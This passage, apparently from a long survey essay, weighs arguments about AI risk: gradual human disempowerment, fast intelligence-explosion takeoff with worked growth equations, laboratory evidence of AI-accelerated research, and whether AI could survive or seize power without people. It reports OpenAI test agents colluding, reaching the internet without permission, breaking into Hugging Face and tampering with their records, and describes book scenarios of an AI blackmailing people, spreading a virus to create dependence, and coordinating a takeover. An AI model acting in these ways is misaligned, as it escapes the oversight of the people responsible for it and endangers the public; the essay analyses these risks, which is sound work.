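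This process can start before full automation. If students expect AI to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, and employers will spend less on teaching them. The shortage of skilled people then becomes another reason to use AI.

Governments need people as taxpayers, workers, officials and soldiers. Even a totalitarian state has to staff its security forces with people, who can refuse orders. In Leipzig in October 1989, East German forces let some 70,000 demonstrators march, and the regime collapsed soon afterwards. A government with automated police and surveillance would depend less on people's willingness to obey.

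The argument about culture is less familiar. In the past, ideas needed people to spread them, so a belief that destroyed its believers tended to die out with them. Now AI systems can produce and pass on ideas too. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, occasionally hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, where they became training data for later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting could make a quite different model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, behave like Sydney. The harm was small, but the pattern had spread partly because AI models could easily reproduce it.

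This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, without deceiving anyone or seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people's loss of influence could become irreversible and might even lead to human extinction. They distinguish a relative loss, in which people grow richer but have less and less say in decisions, from an absolute loss, in which people can no longer secure basic necessities. In the second case, AI businesses might outbid people for land and energy even as the economy grew.

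### A state that lives on AI firms

In a hypothetical country of 10 million people, the state at first raises $80 billion a year from taxes on wages and spending, and $20 billion from taxes on company profits. Twenty years later, AI firms do most of the work. The state raises $20 billion a year from people and $180 billion from AI firms, so its revenue has doubled.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
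| Revenue from people | $80 billion | $20 billion |
| Revenue from companies | $20 billion | $180 billion |
| Loss if people withhold a tenth of their taxes | $8 billion (8% of revenue) | $2 billion (1%) |
| Loss if companies paying a quarter of company taxes leave | $5 billion (5%) | $45 billion (22.5%) |

The government can afford the $100 billion a year needed to pay every citizen $10,000, and most people may be better off than before. But a tax strike, which would once have frightened the finance minister, is now a minor nuisance, and a few AI firms can cause a national emergency by threatening to move abroad.

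The state also loses a financial reason to invest in its people. Suppose a $1 billion school programme once raised later wages enough to bring in $1.5 billion in tax. If wages now yield only a quarter as much tax, the same programme brings in less than $0.4 billion. It no longer pays for itself, though ministers might still fund it because they care about children or because parents vote.

Kulveit and colleagues compare such a country to a "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue and can therefore neglect its citizens. Norway has earned a great deal from oil and remained a democracy, which suggests that good institutions can survive when a state has a large income that doesn't come from its citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found the oil, and the state still needs Norwegians to pay taxes, teach in schools and serve in the police. Its example therefore doesn't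 show what happens when a state hardly needs its people for anything.

The annual payment also shows why one institution may not be able to make up for another's failure. The government replaces people's lost wages, but they now depend on it for their income. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. A minister who wanted to discourage protest could threaten to cut the payments, which was not possible when people lived on wages from thousands of employers.

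AI firms could use their profits to lobby ministers and to pay for advertising that makes automation seem natural and opposition foolish. A friendlier public would make it easier for ministers to relax the rules, which would raise the firms' profits further. The tobacco industry spent decades influencing both policy and public attitudes in a similar way.

### Two earlier warnings

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a related process in *What failure looks like* (2019). AI is easiest to train on goals that people can measure, so society may get much better at reaching those goals than at getting what it wants. For example, a police force can measure reported crimes more easily than safety, but an AI trained to reduce reports might discourage victims from coming forward. As such systems take over more decisions, people find it harder to notice or correct the gap between what is measured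 and what they want. Christiano also feared that some systems would learn to seek influence for its own sake, and that society could become too dependent on automation to recover if many of them failed together.

AI researcher Andrew Critch described a "production web" in a 2021 essay on how a world with many AI systems could fail. In this scenario, companies automate their management one after another because those that don't are too slow. The automated companies trade more and more with each other. For example, a mining company sells metal to a robot maker and buys robots from it to dig more metal. Output grows, but little of it reaches households, and the companies eventually use up resources that people need to live. If one company refused to take part, a competitor would take its place.

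An economist might object that somebody owns the mine and the robot factory and will eventually want to spend the profits. This is a serious objection to Critch's story and to much of Kulveit and colleagues' case.

### Would ownership and votes be enough?

People don't have to work to own shares or vote. Pensioners in many democracies have considerable political power even though few have jobs and none will be drafted. If citizens owned most of the AI firms in the invented country through a public fund, those firms could hardly threaten to leave, and the annual payment would be a dividend instead of a gift from the government.

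Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might share in the wealth from AI through ownership or redistribution, but doubt that this would preserve their influence over decisions. Shareholders who can't follow what a company is doing have to rely on AI to tell them whether to replace its managers. Pensioners receive an income without working, but they live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and other people enforce their rights. Shares also have value only while courts and police uphold the owners' rights. A public fund that distributed the wealth would need managers, and a government that chose them might control the dividend too. Ownership therefore helps most if it is widespread and the government can't easily take it away.

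AI could also help people defend themselves. A local council that can't afford to examine every contract might have AI read them all overnight, and a tenant could get legal advice as good as the landlord's. The government AI auditors proposed by Evans and colleagues and the competing AI critics proposed by Drexler would do similar work. If these tools are cheap, citizens might be able to supervise powerful institutions better than they do now, even after losing their bargaining power as workers.

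However, the landlord and the companies under audit will have AI too, and probably more of it. Somebody must also have the authority to stop any abuse that is found, and in Perez's incidents often nobody did. People who no longer do the work themselves might also need one AI to judge another's audit.

The two sides also disagree about the value of AI's obedience. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler says AI has an advantage over employees with ambitions of their own because it can be more predictable and easier to direct. Kulveit and colleagues expect rulers to want AI for the same reason, since it will not take bribes, build a rival power base or refuse an order on grounds of conscience. Replacing officials with obedient AI removes both those who are corrupt and those who would refuse unethical orders, so whether it improves an organisation depends on who gives the orders.

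The American order that removed Fable 5 within hours suggests that governments still have a great deal of power over AI companies. But the United States doesn't depend on AI firms for most of its revenue. The government in the invented country would have had $180 billion at stake, which would have given it reason to hesitate before issuing such an order. The American order also used the state's power over a company, which is different from citizens' power over the state.

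People could find it hard to notice a slow loss of influence while incomes were rising. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, and tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. They also suggest watching whether laws become too complex for people to understand. They admit that nobody has a convincing plan for stopping the loss of influence. Weyl expected AI systems cut off from people to become unstable, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that such systems might run well.

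Drexler can therefore agree with Kulveit and colleagues that people will sit on the boards, sign the plans and vote in the elections. They disagree about whether those people will keep real leverage, meaning that others must change course when they refuse. A hospital director who adds nothing to a plan still has leverage as long as the bank, the builders and the courts will not proceed without her signature.

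## Could AI become far more capable before it is widely embedded?

Drexler and Kulveit assume that powerful AI will reach people through companies, governments and other institutions. But AI might become extremely capable inside one laboratory while hospitals and banks still use much weaker systems. The rules and fallbacks that society had developed for the weaker AI might make little difference. Alternatively, institutions might adopt AI before it starts to improve rapidly, and then become unable to manage it.

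### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this question on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. Yudkowsky thought that one project's AI could go from below human level to far above it so quickly that it became more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Hanson expected growth to be spread across an economy whose members bought, sold and copied one another's improvements.

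Yudkowsky's main reason was that an AI can work on its own design. An AI that finds a better way to design AI can use the improved version to look for the next improvement, whereas an engineer who finds a better way to make steel still has the same brain. He compared this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, it releases more neutrons, and the reaction grows only if, on average, more than one of them splits another atom. The team spent weeks stacking uranium and graphite without any dramatic result, but once the average reached 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes.

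He also used human evolution as an example. A human brain is only three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's and similar in design, yet only people have built cities and rockets. If a modest change to a brain can make that much difference, a modest change to an AI might too.

Drawing on economic history, Hanson estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people hunted and gathered, every 900 years when they farmed and every 15 years once they had industry. Another jump of that size would make the economy double within weeks. But neither the first factory nor any village of early farmers overtook the rest of the world, because others copied their methods or traded with them. Hanson also thought that progress comes mostly from many small ideas, and that a capable AI would need more knowledge than any one team could assemble.

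Hanson therefore accepted that growth might become extraordinarily fast. The two men disagreed mainly about whether it would happen in one place.

Yudkowsky and Hanson could each cite later developments in their favor. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and within three days it was stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that an AI can improve rapidly with little borrowed knowledge, while Hanson objected that one game is a poor guide to general ability. Language models look more like Hanson's forecast in one respect, since developers train them on text by millions of people and soon reproduce each other's methods. But Hanson also expected firms to trade parts of AI systems. Instead, a few companies each build a large general model, which is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind.

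### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead large enough to let one actor or system dominate all others. An AI with such a lead would not need to be embedded in society, because it could impose its will from outside.

Whether the leading project gets that far ahead depends on how long its lead is compared with the time AI takes to go from human level to far beyond it. Leads in past technology races have varied. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, but launched a satellite less than four months before it. A four-month lead would be enough if the change took a week, because the leader would finish before anyone else began. If the change took decades, several rivals would go through it at the same time. Bostrom thought either outcome was possible if it took months or a few years.

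The atomic bomb is also a reason for doubt. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years and did not take over the world. It had few bombs at first, and its leaders had moral and political reasons not to use them that way. Bostrom replied that an AI pursuing a goal might lack many of the inhibitions that restrain people and governments. That is plausible, but the AI would still need enough weapons, or something equivalent, to take over the world.

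### How AI research could accelerate itself

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues set out the modern version of Yudkowsky's argument. As AI gets better at research, a company effectively gains more and faster researchers, who then produce better AI. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a company can use a better model in its own research almost immediately, whereas better chips usually take years to design and manufacture.

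They estimate the size of such a workforce by counting tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. The largest AI companies employ thousands. The estimate describes a possible future workforce, because it assumes that AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

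Whether this feedback accelerates or fades depends on the returns to research effort, or r. The derivation starts with an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

rate of improvement in A = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software, roughly how much useful work a company gets from the same chips, and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how strongly progress responds to extra researchers, and β measures how much harder each advance makes the next one. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate:

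growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

Once AI does all the research, E rises in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Replacing E with a constant times A gives:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

Chan and colleagues define r as λ ÷ β. As the software improves, the growth rate rises if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1, a threshold like the one in Fermi's reactor.

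In this equation, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. In the simplest version, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, so λ is 1, β is 1/r, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. That is 0.79 times as long when r is 1.5 and 1.19 times as long when r is 0.8. The table shows the result if the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

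| Doubling | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Third | 6.4 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Fourth | 7.6 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Fifth | 9.0 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| All five | 33 | 22.5 | 15 |

Even at r = 0.8 the software improves 32-fold in under three years. What fades is the pace.

### The estimate of a tenfold speed-up

Chan and colleagues take their values of r from Ho and Whitfill, who studied the history of three areas of AI research and found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaged across the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Software progress currently doubles the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today.

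The 17 months start when AI has taken over all of AI research, which has not happened yet. They also depend on an odd value of λ, 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Chan and colleagues warn that extra researchers tend to duplicate one another's work. With the same r but λ at 1, a tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months, which is not enough of a delay to change what a government should do about it.

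The equation can't hold for long. With the averaged values, progress becomes infinite after 19 months, two months after the tenfold point. Chan and colleagues accept that this is impossible, because some problems have to be solved in order and hardware has a maximum speed. Economists have also tested such equations mainly on growth of a few per cent a year. At most, the calculation is a guide to how an intelligence explosion might begin.

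### Four sources of friction

The first obstacle is diminishing returns, since researchers find the easy improvements first. The values of r already include this effect, but they are very uncertain. The 90% intervals for the three areas are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two extend below 1, so progress in those areas might well fade. The estimates may also be too high because companies' computing power grew rapidly over the same period, and some of the progress that Ho and Whitfill credited to researchers may have come from the extra chips. For example, the transformer, the design behind most language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. But most estimates omit improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r.

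Computing power is a separate constraint, because testing an idea takes chips as well as a researcher. Without chips for their experiments, twenty million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting. Whether this prevents an explosion depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in a very large model. If experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion. More efficient algorithms wouldn't solve the problem, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for full-size training by the same proportion. If researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, as they already do in some cases, the constraint is much looser. Training data could also run short. Models can generate and check their own practice problems in mathematics and coding, but data for biology may have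 to come from slow physical experiments.

Some research tasks may also be hard to automate. If AI does 90% of the work 100 times as fast and people do the other 10% at their usual speed, the whole job takes 10.9% as long as before, so it is about nine times as fast. If AI does 99% of the work, the job becomes about 50 times as fast. A few hard-to-automate tasks can therefore limit progress a great deal, but automating each one brings a larger gain than automating the one before. Chan and colleagues found no data on which tasks will be hard to automate.

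Finally, training a leading model can take three months or more. If each new model takes that long, it is hard to see how a company could fit a year of progress into five weeks. The company could keep improving one model after its main training, or find ways to train equally capable models faster, but nobody knows how much either would help.

The frictions could combine. An r of 1.3 would permit an explosion with unlimited computing power but might not with a fixed number of chips. Chan and colleagues conclude that the evidence is consistent with an explosion but that the gains so far have been too small to start one. Chan's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, so people at these companies take the possibility seriously, though they also benefit if their products seem powerful.

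### Evidence from inside the laboratories

The most influential recent evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, measured on the company's version of a general capability index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Based on all its evidence, METR estimated a speed-up of about 2 times and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3.

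A doubling matters partly because Anthropic had chosen it as a warning threshold. The company had promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI helped it make two years of progress in one, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026). In August, Anthropic said it did not believe it had reached that point. METR concluded that the company's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026).

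Anthropic staff who used its best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. The large gap between 12 and two means either that they overestimated, as people often do when they rate their own productivity, or that something other than their work was limiting progress, such as the supply of chips for experiments. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check METR's conclusion.

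Google's figures are less dramatic. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its newest large model, reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. According to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), the company's index of 92 tests rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. That is 30% faster, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the data fit both a modest acceleration and none. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more investment and computing power. Kavukcuoglu's later remark crediting AI's help has a different emphasis, but it may be compatible with these results, because AI can contribute a lot to a model without making the next one arrive sooner.

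In November 2026 METR reported that public models succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person up to 27 hours, and that this task length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would succeed as often on projects that take a person three months, or about 500 working hours, in about 15 months.

Work inside the companies suggests a shorter horizon. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. This means they succeeded about half the time on tasks of around three hours, well short of 27 hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that this gap between benchmarks and real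 work is growing, because benchmark tasks have clear right answers while daily work is messy.

The two findings are easier to reconcile than Naam suggests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the model's answers and reward correct ones. AI research includes many tasks of this kind, such as making a program run faster, but also decisions about what to study that nobody can check for months. Naam is right that the level of capability is lower than the benchmarks suggest, but it is still rising fast on OpenAI's own tasks, where success rates doubled in seven months.

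### Forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, changed its forecast five days after METR's report. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had barely moved. They and others now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather keep its AI and lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

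*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses several methods, which give dates from early 2027 to mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several extend the same few months of Anthropic's data and the forecasters call METR's report their biggest single source. Before that report appeared, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up they now infer. This could mean that AI is progressing unusually fast, that the model was poor, or that METR's estimate is too high.

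Others are more cautious. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half. The researcher Ege Erdil, in a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in late November 2026, gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

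In 2025 Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that most of AI's economic value would come from automating ordinary work across the economy rather than from automating research. If so, companies would put AI into millions of jobs before it could run a laboratory, and it would be embedded long before it was superhuman. The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI are evidence against that order, since AI research is now among the kinds of work where AI does the largest share. That order is still possible, because the last few research tasks could take longer to automate than most office work.

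### Fast is not the same as sudden

An intelligence explosion could be very fast without a sudden jump. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, each doubling of software quality makes progress only 1.31 times as fast. A company would pass through two, three and five times today's pace before reaching ten times. The reaction in Fermi's reactor also grew smoothly, and his team could watch the instruments and shut it down after 28 minutes.

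A sudden jump would need another cause, such as an insight that makes an AI far better overnight. Yudkowsky considered that likely and used the comparison of human and chimpanzee brains to support it. The laboratories' figures don't resemble such a jump so far. Anthropic's line became about twice as steep in late 2025, but it still shows steady growth.

Smooth progress can, however, look like a jump to people outside the laboratory. According to METR, Anthropic trained three internal models between the summer and October of 2026 that were better than any it had released. If a company withholds several generations of models and then releases the latest, the public sees several generations of progress at once. The size of the jump depends on the company's release decisions as much as on the technology.

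What AI can do is also different from how widely society uses it. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) points out that even a rapid explosion in capabilities inside the laboratories could take much longer to change daily life.

Slow adoption delays the benefits of AI more reliably than the harms. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and inject it into each recipient. Similarly, an AI can attack computers whose owners never agreed to use it.

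An incident in July 2026 showed that keeping an AI out of hospitals and banks is not enough to stop it from reaching them. OpenAI had given about 1,200 internal agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents set up a makeshift message board to coordinate, gained access to the internet without permission, and broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data, to get private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done, but they did not gain control of anything important.

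### Institutions at ten times the speed

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask readers to imagine that all the technology of the century after 1925 had arrived within ten years. The first atomic bomb test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. If political events had accelerated too, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum.

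They add that speeding everything up equally would change nothing, because everyone would also think faster. The danger is that people and institutions would not speed up. A better comparison is a century at normal speed in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

At ten times today's pace, a board that met every three months would have to catch up on the equivalent of two and a half years of progress at each meeting. The Pentagon's seven-month removal of Claude would span the equivalent of nearly six years, so the model would be far out of date by the time the Pentagon finished removing it. Institutions could let AI make more decisions, which might help them keep up but would leave people with less control. They could also give specific officials the power to act within hours, as the order against Fable 5 did, but they would have to arrange this beforehand.

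Some slow institutions would still matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to accelerate less in fields that need slow or costly experiments, such as drug development. Chan and colleagues also allow that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. In those fields, the people who control factories, clinics and permits could still refuse to cooperate.

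### Who would know, and who could step in

When AI is widely embedded, many outsiders can notice that it has changed, because hospitals see different triage decisions and programmers see better code. Few people besides a developer's employees can tell when the most capable AI changes if it is used only inside that company. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that outsiders struggle to judge the pace of AI development because most research happens inside the leading companies.

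METR could see more because Anthropic invited it in, but Anthropic then redacted much of what METR found. McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help others accelerate too. The second reason is serious, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Chan and colleagues want governments to require reports on how much research AI does and how fast AI is improving, because existing rules don't adequately cover AI that a company uses only for its own research.

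Stopping such an AI would do society little harm. No patient depends on an unreleased model, so in the earlier calculation of losses from stopping, the daily loss to outsiders is close to zero, and even a small risk would justify a pause. This is the best argument for acting before AI becomes embedded. Governments can also restrict how a model is used inside a laboratory if they have a suitable law, as they did in June when they barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using Fable 5.

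Giving up an AI would be hard for the laboratory, where AI first becomes embedded. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. At the 90th percentile, a researcher's agent use was worth $23,000 a day at list prices. So the only people who know how dangerous an AI is could find it almost indispensable, even if the public could easily do without it.

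Chan and colleagues suggest preparing ways to pause particular research at a data centre and to test AI on networks with no outside connection. They also warn that a government could misuse such powers to hold back every company except one it favoured.

### How close are the rivals?

The leading companies are close together on public measures. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 on a general index in September 2026, one point ahead of another OpenAI model. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. This supports Hanson's view, because methods and abilities are spreading quickly among competitors. But public scores don't include the models that companies keep private.

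A small lead also becomes more valuable as progress accelerates. Suppose two companies with equal numbers of chips follow Chan and colleagues' path four months apart. When the leader fully automates its research, its software is about 1.9 times as efficient as its rival's. Seventeen months later, the rival is still four months behind, but the leader's software is about 17 times as efficient as its rival's, so the leader can run 17 times as many AI researchers. Whether that gives it a decisive strategic advantage depends on what those researchers can do with the physical resources available. A rival that had more chips or stole the leader's model would be less far behind. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model too.

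Close competition makes it less likely that one company or country will dominate, but it also makes each competitor less willing to pause. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea, but President Trump and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed. Chan and colleagues warn that if a government thinks a competitor is about to gain a decisive lead, it could threaten or attack that competitor before losing the power to do so.

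## Could an AI system keep running without people?

One company's AI, however far ahead it gets, still runs on hardware that people power, cool and repair. Cotra, who proposed the idea of a self-sufficient AI population, guesses that today's AI depends on the work of tens of millions of people. She has called for someone to map the whole supply chain and count them. Without such a map, the times in this table are rough estimates. They assume everyone stops work tomorrow but leaves the machines on.

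| What the AI needs | Who supplies it | How long the AI might last without their work |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Power-station staff, line crews, fuel suppliers | Hours to weeks on the grid, then a day or two on backup generators |
| Cooling | Technicians, water companies | Weeks or months while the pumps have power, minutes once they stop |
| Repairs and spare parts | Data-centre staff, parts makers | Months to years, as servers fail one by one |
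| New chips | Chip factories, above all in Taiwan | Several years, until the existing chips wear out |
| Chip-making machines, and materials such as pure quartz | Equipment makers, miners, refiners | No direct effect until the AI needs new chips |

The electricity supply would fail first. Grid operators must constantly balance supply and demand, and a single large user can upset that balance. 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* reports that lights flickered in homes from Washington to Chicago when one data centre disconnected from the grid. Without operators, a few such disconnections could cause a blackout, and no one would be there to restore power.

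Chips would be the last input to fail, but they might be the hardest to restore. In his conversation with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replied that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this knowledge, since chip factories can't keep up with demand. She also expects AI to get better at working out unfamiliar tasks by trial and error.

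### A mind without a body

In 2023, after technology leaders signed open letters warning that AI could cause human extinction, Blair Fix argued on the blog Economics from the Top Down that the warnings made no sense in evolutionary terms. Evolution rewards competence at surviving and reproducing, and most of that competence requires no understanding. Birds fly without a theory of aerodynamics, and people digest food without knowing how. An AI has no such abilities. People design its "metabolism" and supply its energy, and Fix estimated that ChatGPT would last "a few seconds at best" if they cut the power and stopped the repairs. Fix concluded that the existential risk from an AI without a self-maintaining body is "precisely zero", because people could always shut off a rogue program.

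Fix is right that AI depends on people, though that alone doesn't establish the conclusion. The AI would last a few seconds if someone cut the power, but cutting it requires a person who knows there is a problem and can reach the right switch. If a copy of a model has escaped, there may be no such person.

Fix also sets a higher standard for a self-maintaining body than an AI would have to meet. The essay asks where the robots with self-repairing circuits are, and suggests that the best way to get self-sustaining machines would be to design an artificial cell and let it evolve for a billion years. But a robot doesn't need to repair its own circuits if another robot can replace the broken part. The industrial economy as a whole already maintains and reproduces itself, with people doing part of the work. For AI to become self-sufficient, machines would have to take over that part, which is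 very difficult but doesn't require a billion years of evolution.

Machines have also gained some of the skills that Fix thought they lacked. The essay gave driving as an example of a basic human ability that engineers struggled to reproduce. By 2026 Lee, who is generally sceptical about robots, thought the driverless-taxi company Waymo basically had working technology, though it would take years to expand.

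### Getting people to do the work

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the objection that an AI has no body in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they expect a superintelligent AI to start by getting people to act for it, for instance by paying or blackmailing them. It could gain more leverage by hacking infrastructure control systems, and eventually take control of machinery and robots. One of their examples is Truth Terminal, a language model with an account on the social network X. It asked for money to rent a server, and donations from its audience left it with more than $50 million in cryptocurrency.

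Truth Terminal is good evidence that people will give money to an AI, but its donors were supporting a public curiosity, and there is no sign that they would have helped it against other people. But an AI would not need to recruit most of the workers it depends on. An electricity company already pays the staff of its power station, and they will keep working whatever the data centre it supplies is being used for.

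The book also includes a fictional story in which the AI makes people need it. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the AI releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, knowing that people will turn to it for cures. People could still shut this AI down by refusing to run the power stations, but they would lose their best hope of treatment.

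An AI could also wait. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares sketch a future without any sudden breakthrough. Companies build AI more and more deeply into the economy and patch its faults as they appear. This mostly works until an ordinary day when AI systems acting together could succeed at "cutting humanity out of the loop". No AI would need a secret robot factory, because companies would already have built the robots for their own reasons. This scenario begins much like the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but it ends with a deliberate takeover.

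An AI also doesn't have to survive to do great harm. Cotra points out that AIs would need to be self-sufficient before they killed everyone, or they would destroy themselves too. But this would restrain an AI only if its goals required it to keep running and it correctly judged its dependence on people. It would not restrain a terrorist who used AI to design a weapon. Viruses, one of Fix's examples of competence without understanding, have no metabolism because they rely on their hosts' cells. If an AI helped someone make a dangerous virus, the virus would keep spreading after people unplugged the AI.

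### Is intelligence enough?

In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, his review of the book for Understanding AI, Lee disputes the argument that greater intelligence would give AI physical power. He expects AI to become more intelligent than people and agrees that developers can't reliably give it the goals they want, but he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares greatly overestimate what it could then do.

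Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligent AI would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA" and start designing life forms to serve as its factories. Lee points out that this is in tension with an earlier part of their book, which argues that evolution's results are unpredictable in detail however clever the observer is. If living things are that complex, the AI would have to test its designs, and experiments are slow. This is a strong objection to the one-week estimate, but a weaker one to the idea that an AI could design such life forms at all, because a designer doesn't have to predict everything about an organism to make a useful one. People already engineer bacteria to produce insulin, although learning how took years of laboratory work.

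Lee also argues that a rogue AI would begin with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. The physicists who built the atomic bomb and the mathematicians who broke Nazi codes were smarter than the politicians they worked for, yet none of them gained much political power, because only the government could supply the uranium plants and the radio stations. The comparison shows that intelligence doesn't automatically bring power. But these scientists weren't trying to take over, so it doesn't show that the politicians could have held off a group of geniuses who were.

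The Argument's reviewer instead compares people trying to contain a superintelligent AI to small children trying to trap a parent in a room so that they can eat ice cream. The children would fail because they don't know what it would take, and people's plans might be just as naive. But parents also own the house and control the money. A five-year-old who paid the parent's wages would be in a better position, and people are closer to that position while AI still depends on them.

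Finally, Lee points out that a person can usually get an even game against a chess engine by running another copy of it and playing its moves. People facing a rogue AI could likewise ask other AI systems for advice, and he expects rival companies to be only a few months behind the leader. This would help a great deal if the advisers were loyal, but people couldn't assume they were, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had coordinated when they were supposed to work separately.

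### What robots can do so far

An AI that planned to replace its human workers would need far better robots than those on sale in 2026. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, estimated production of five kinds:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for yearly production to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
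| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

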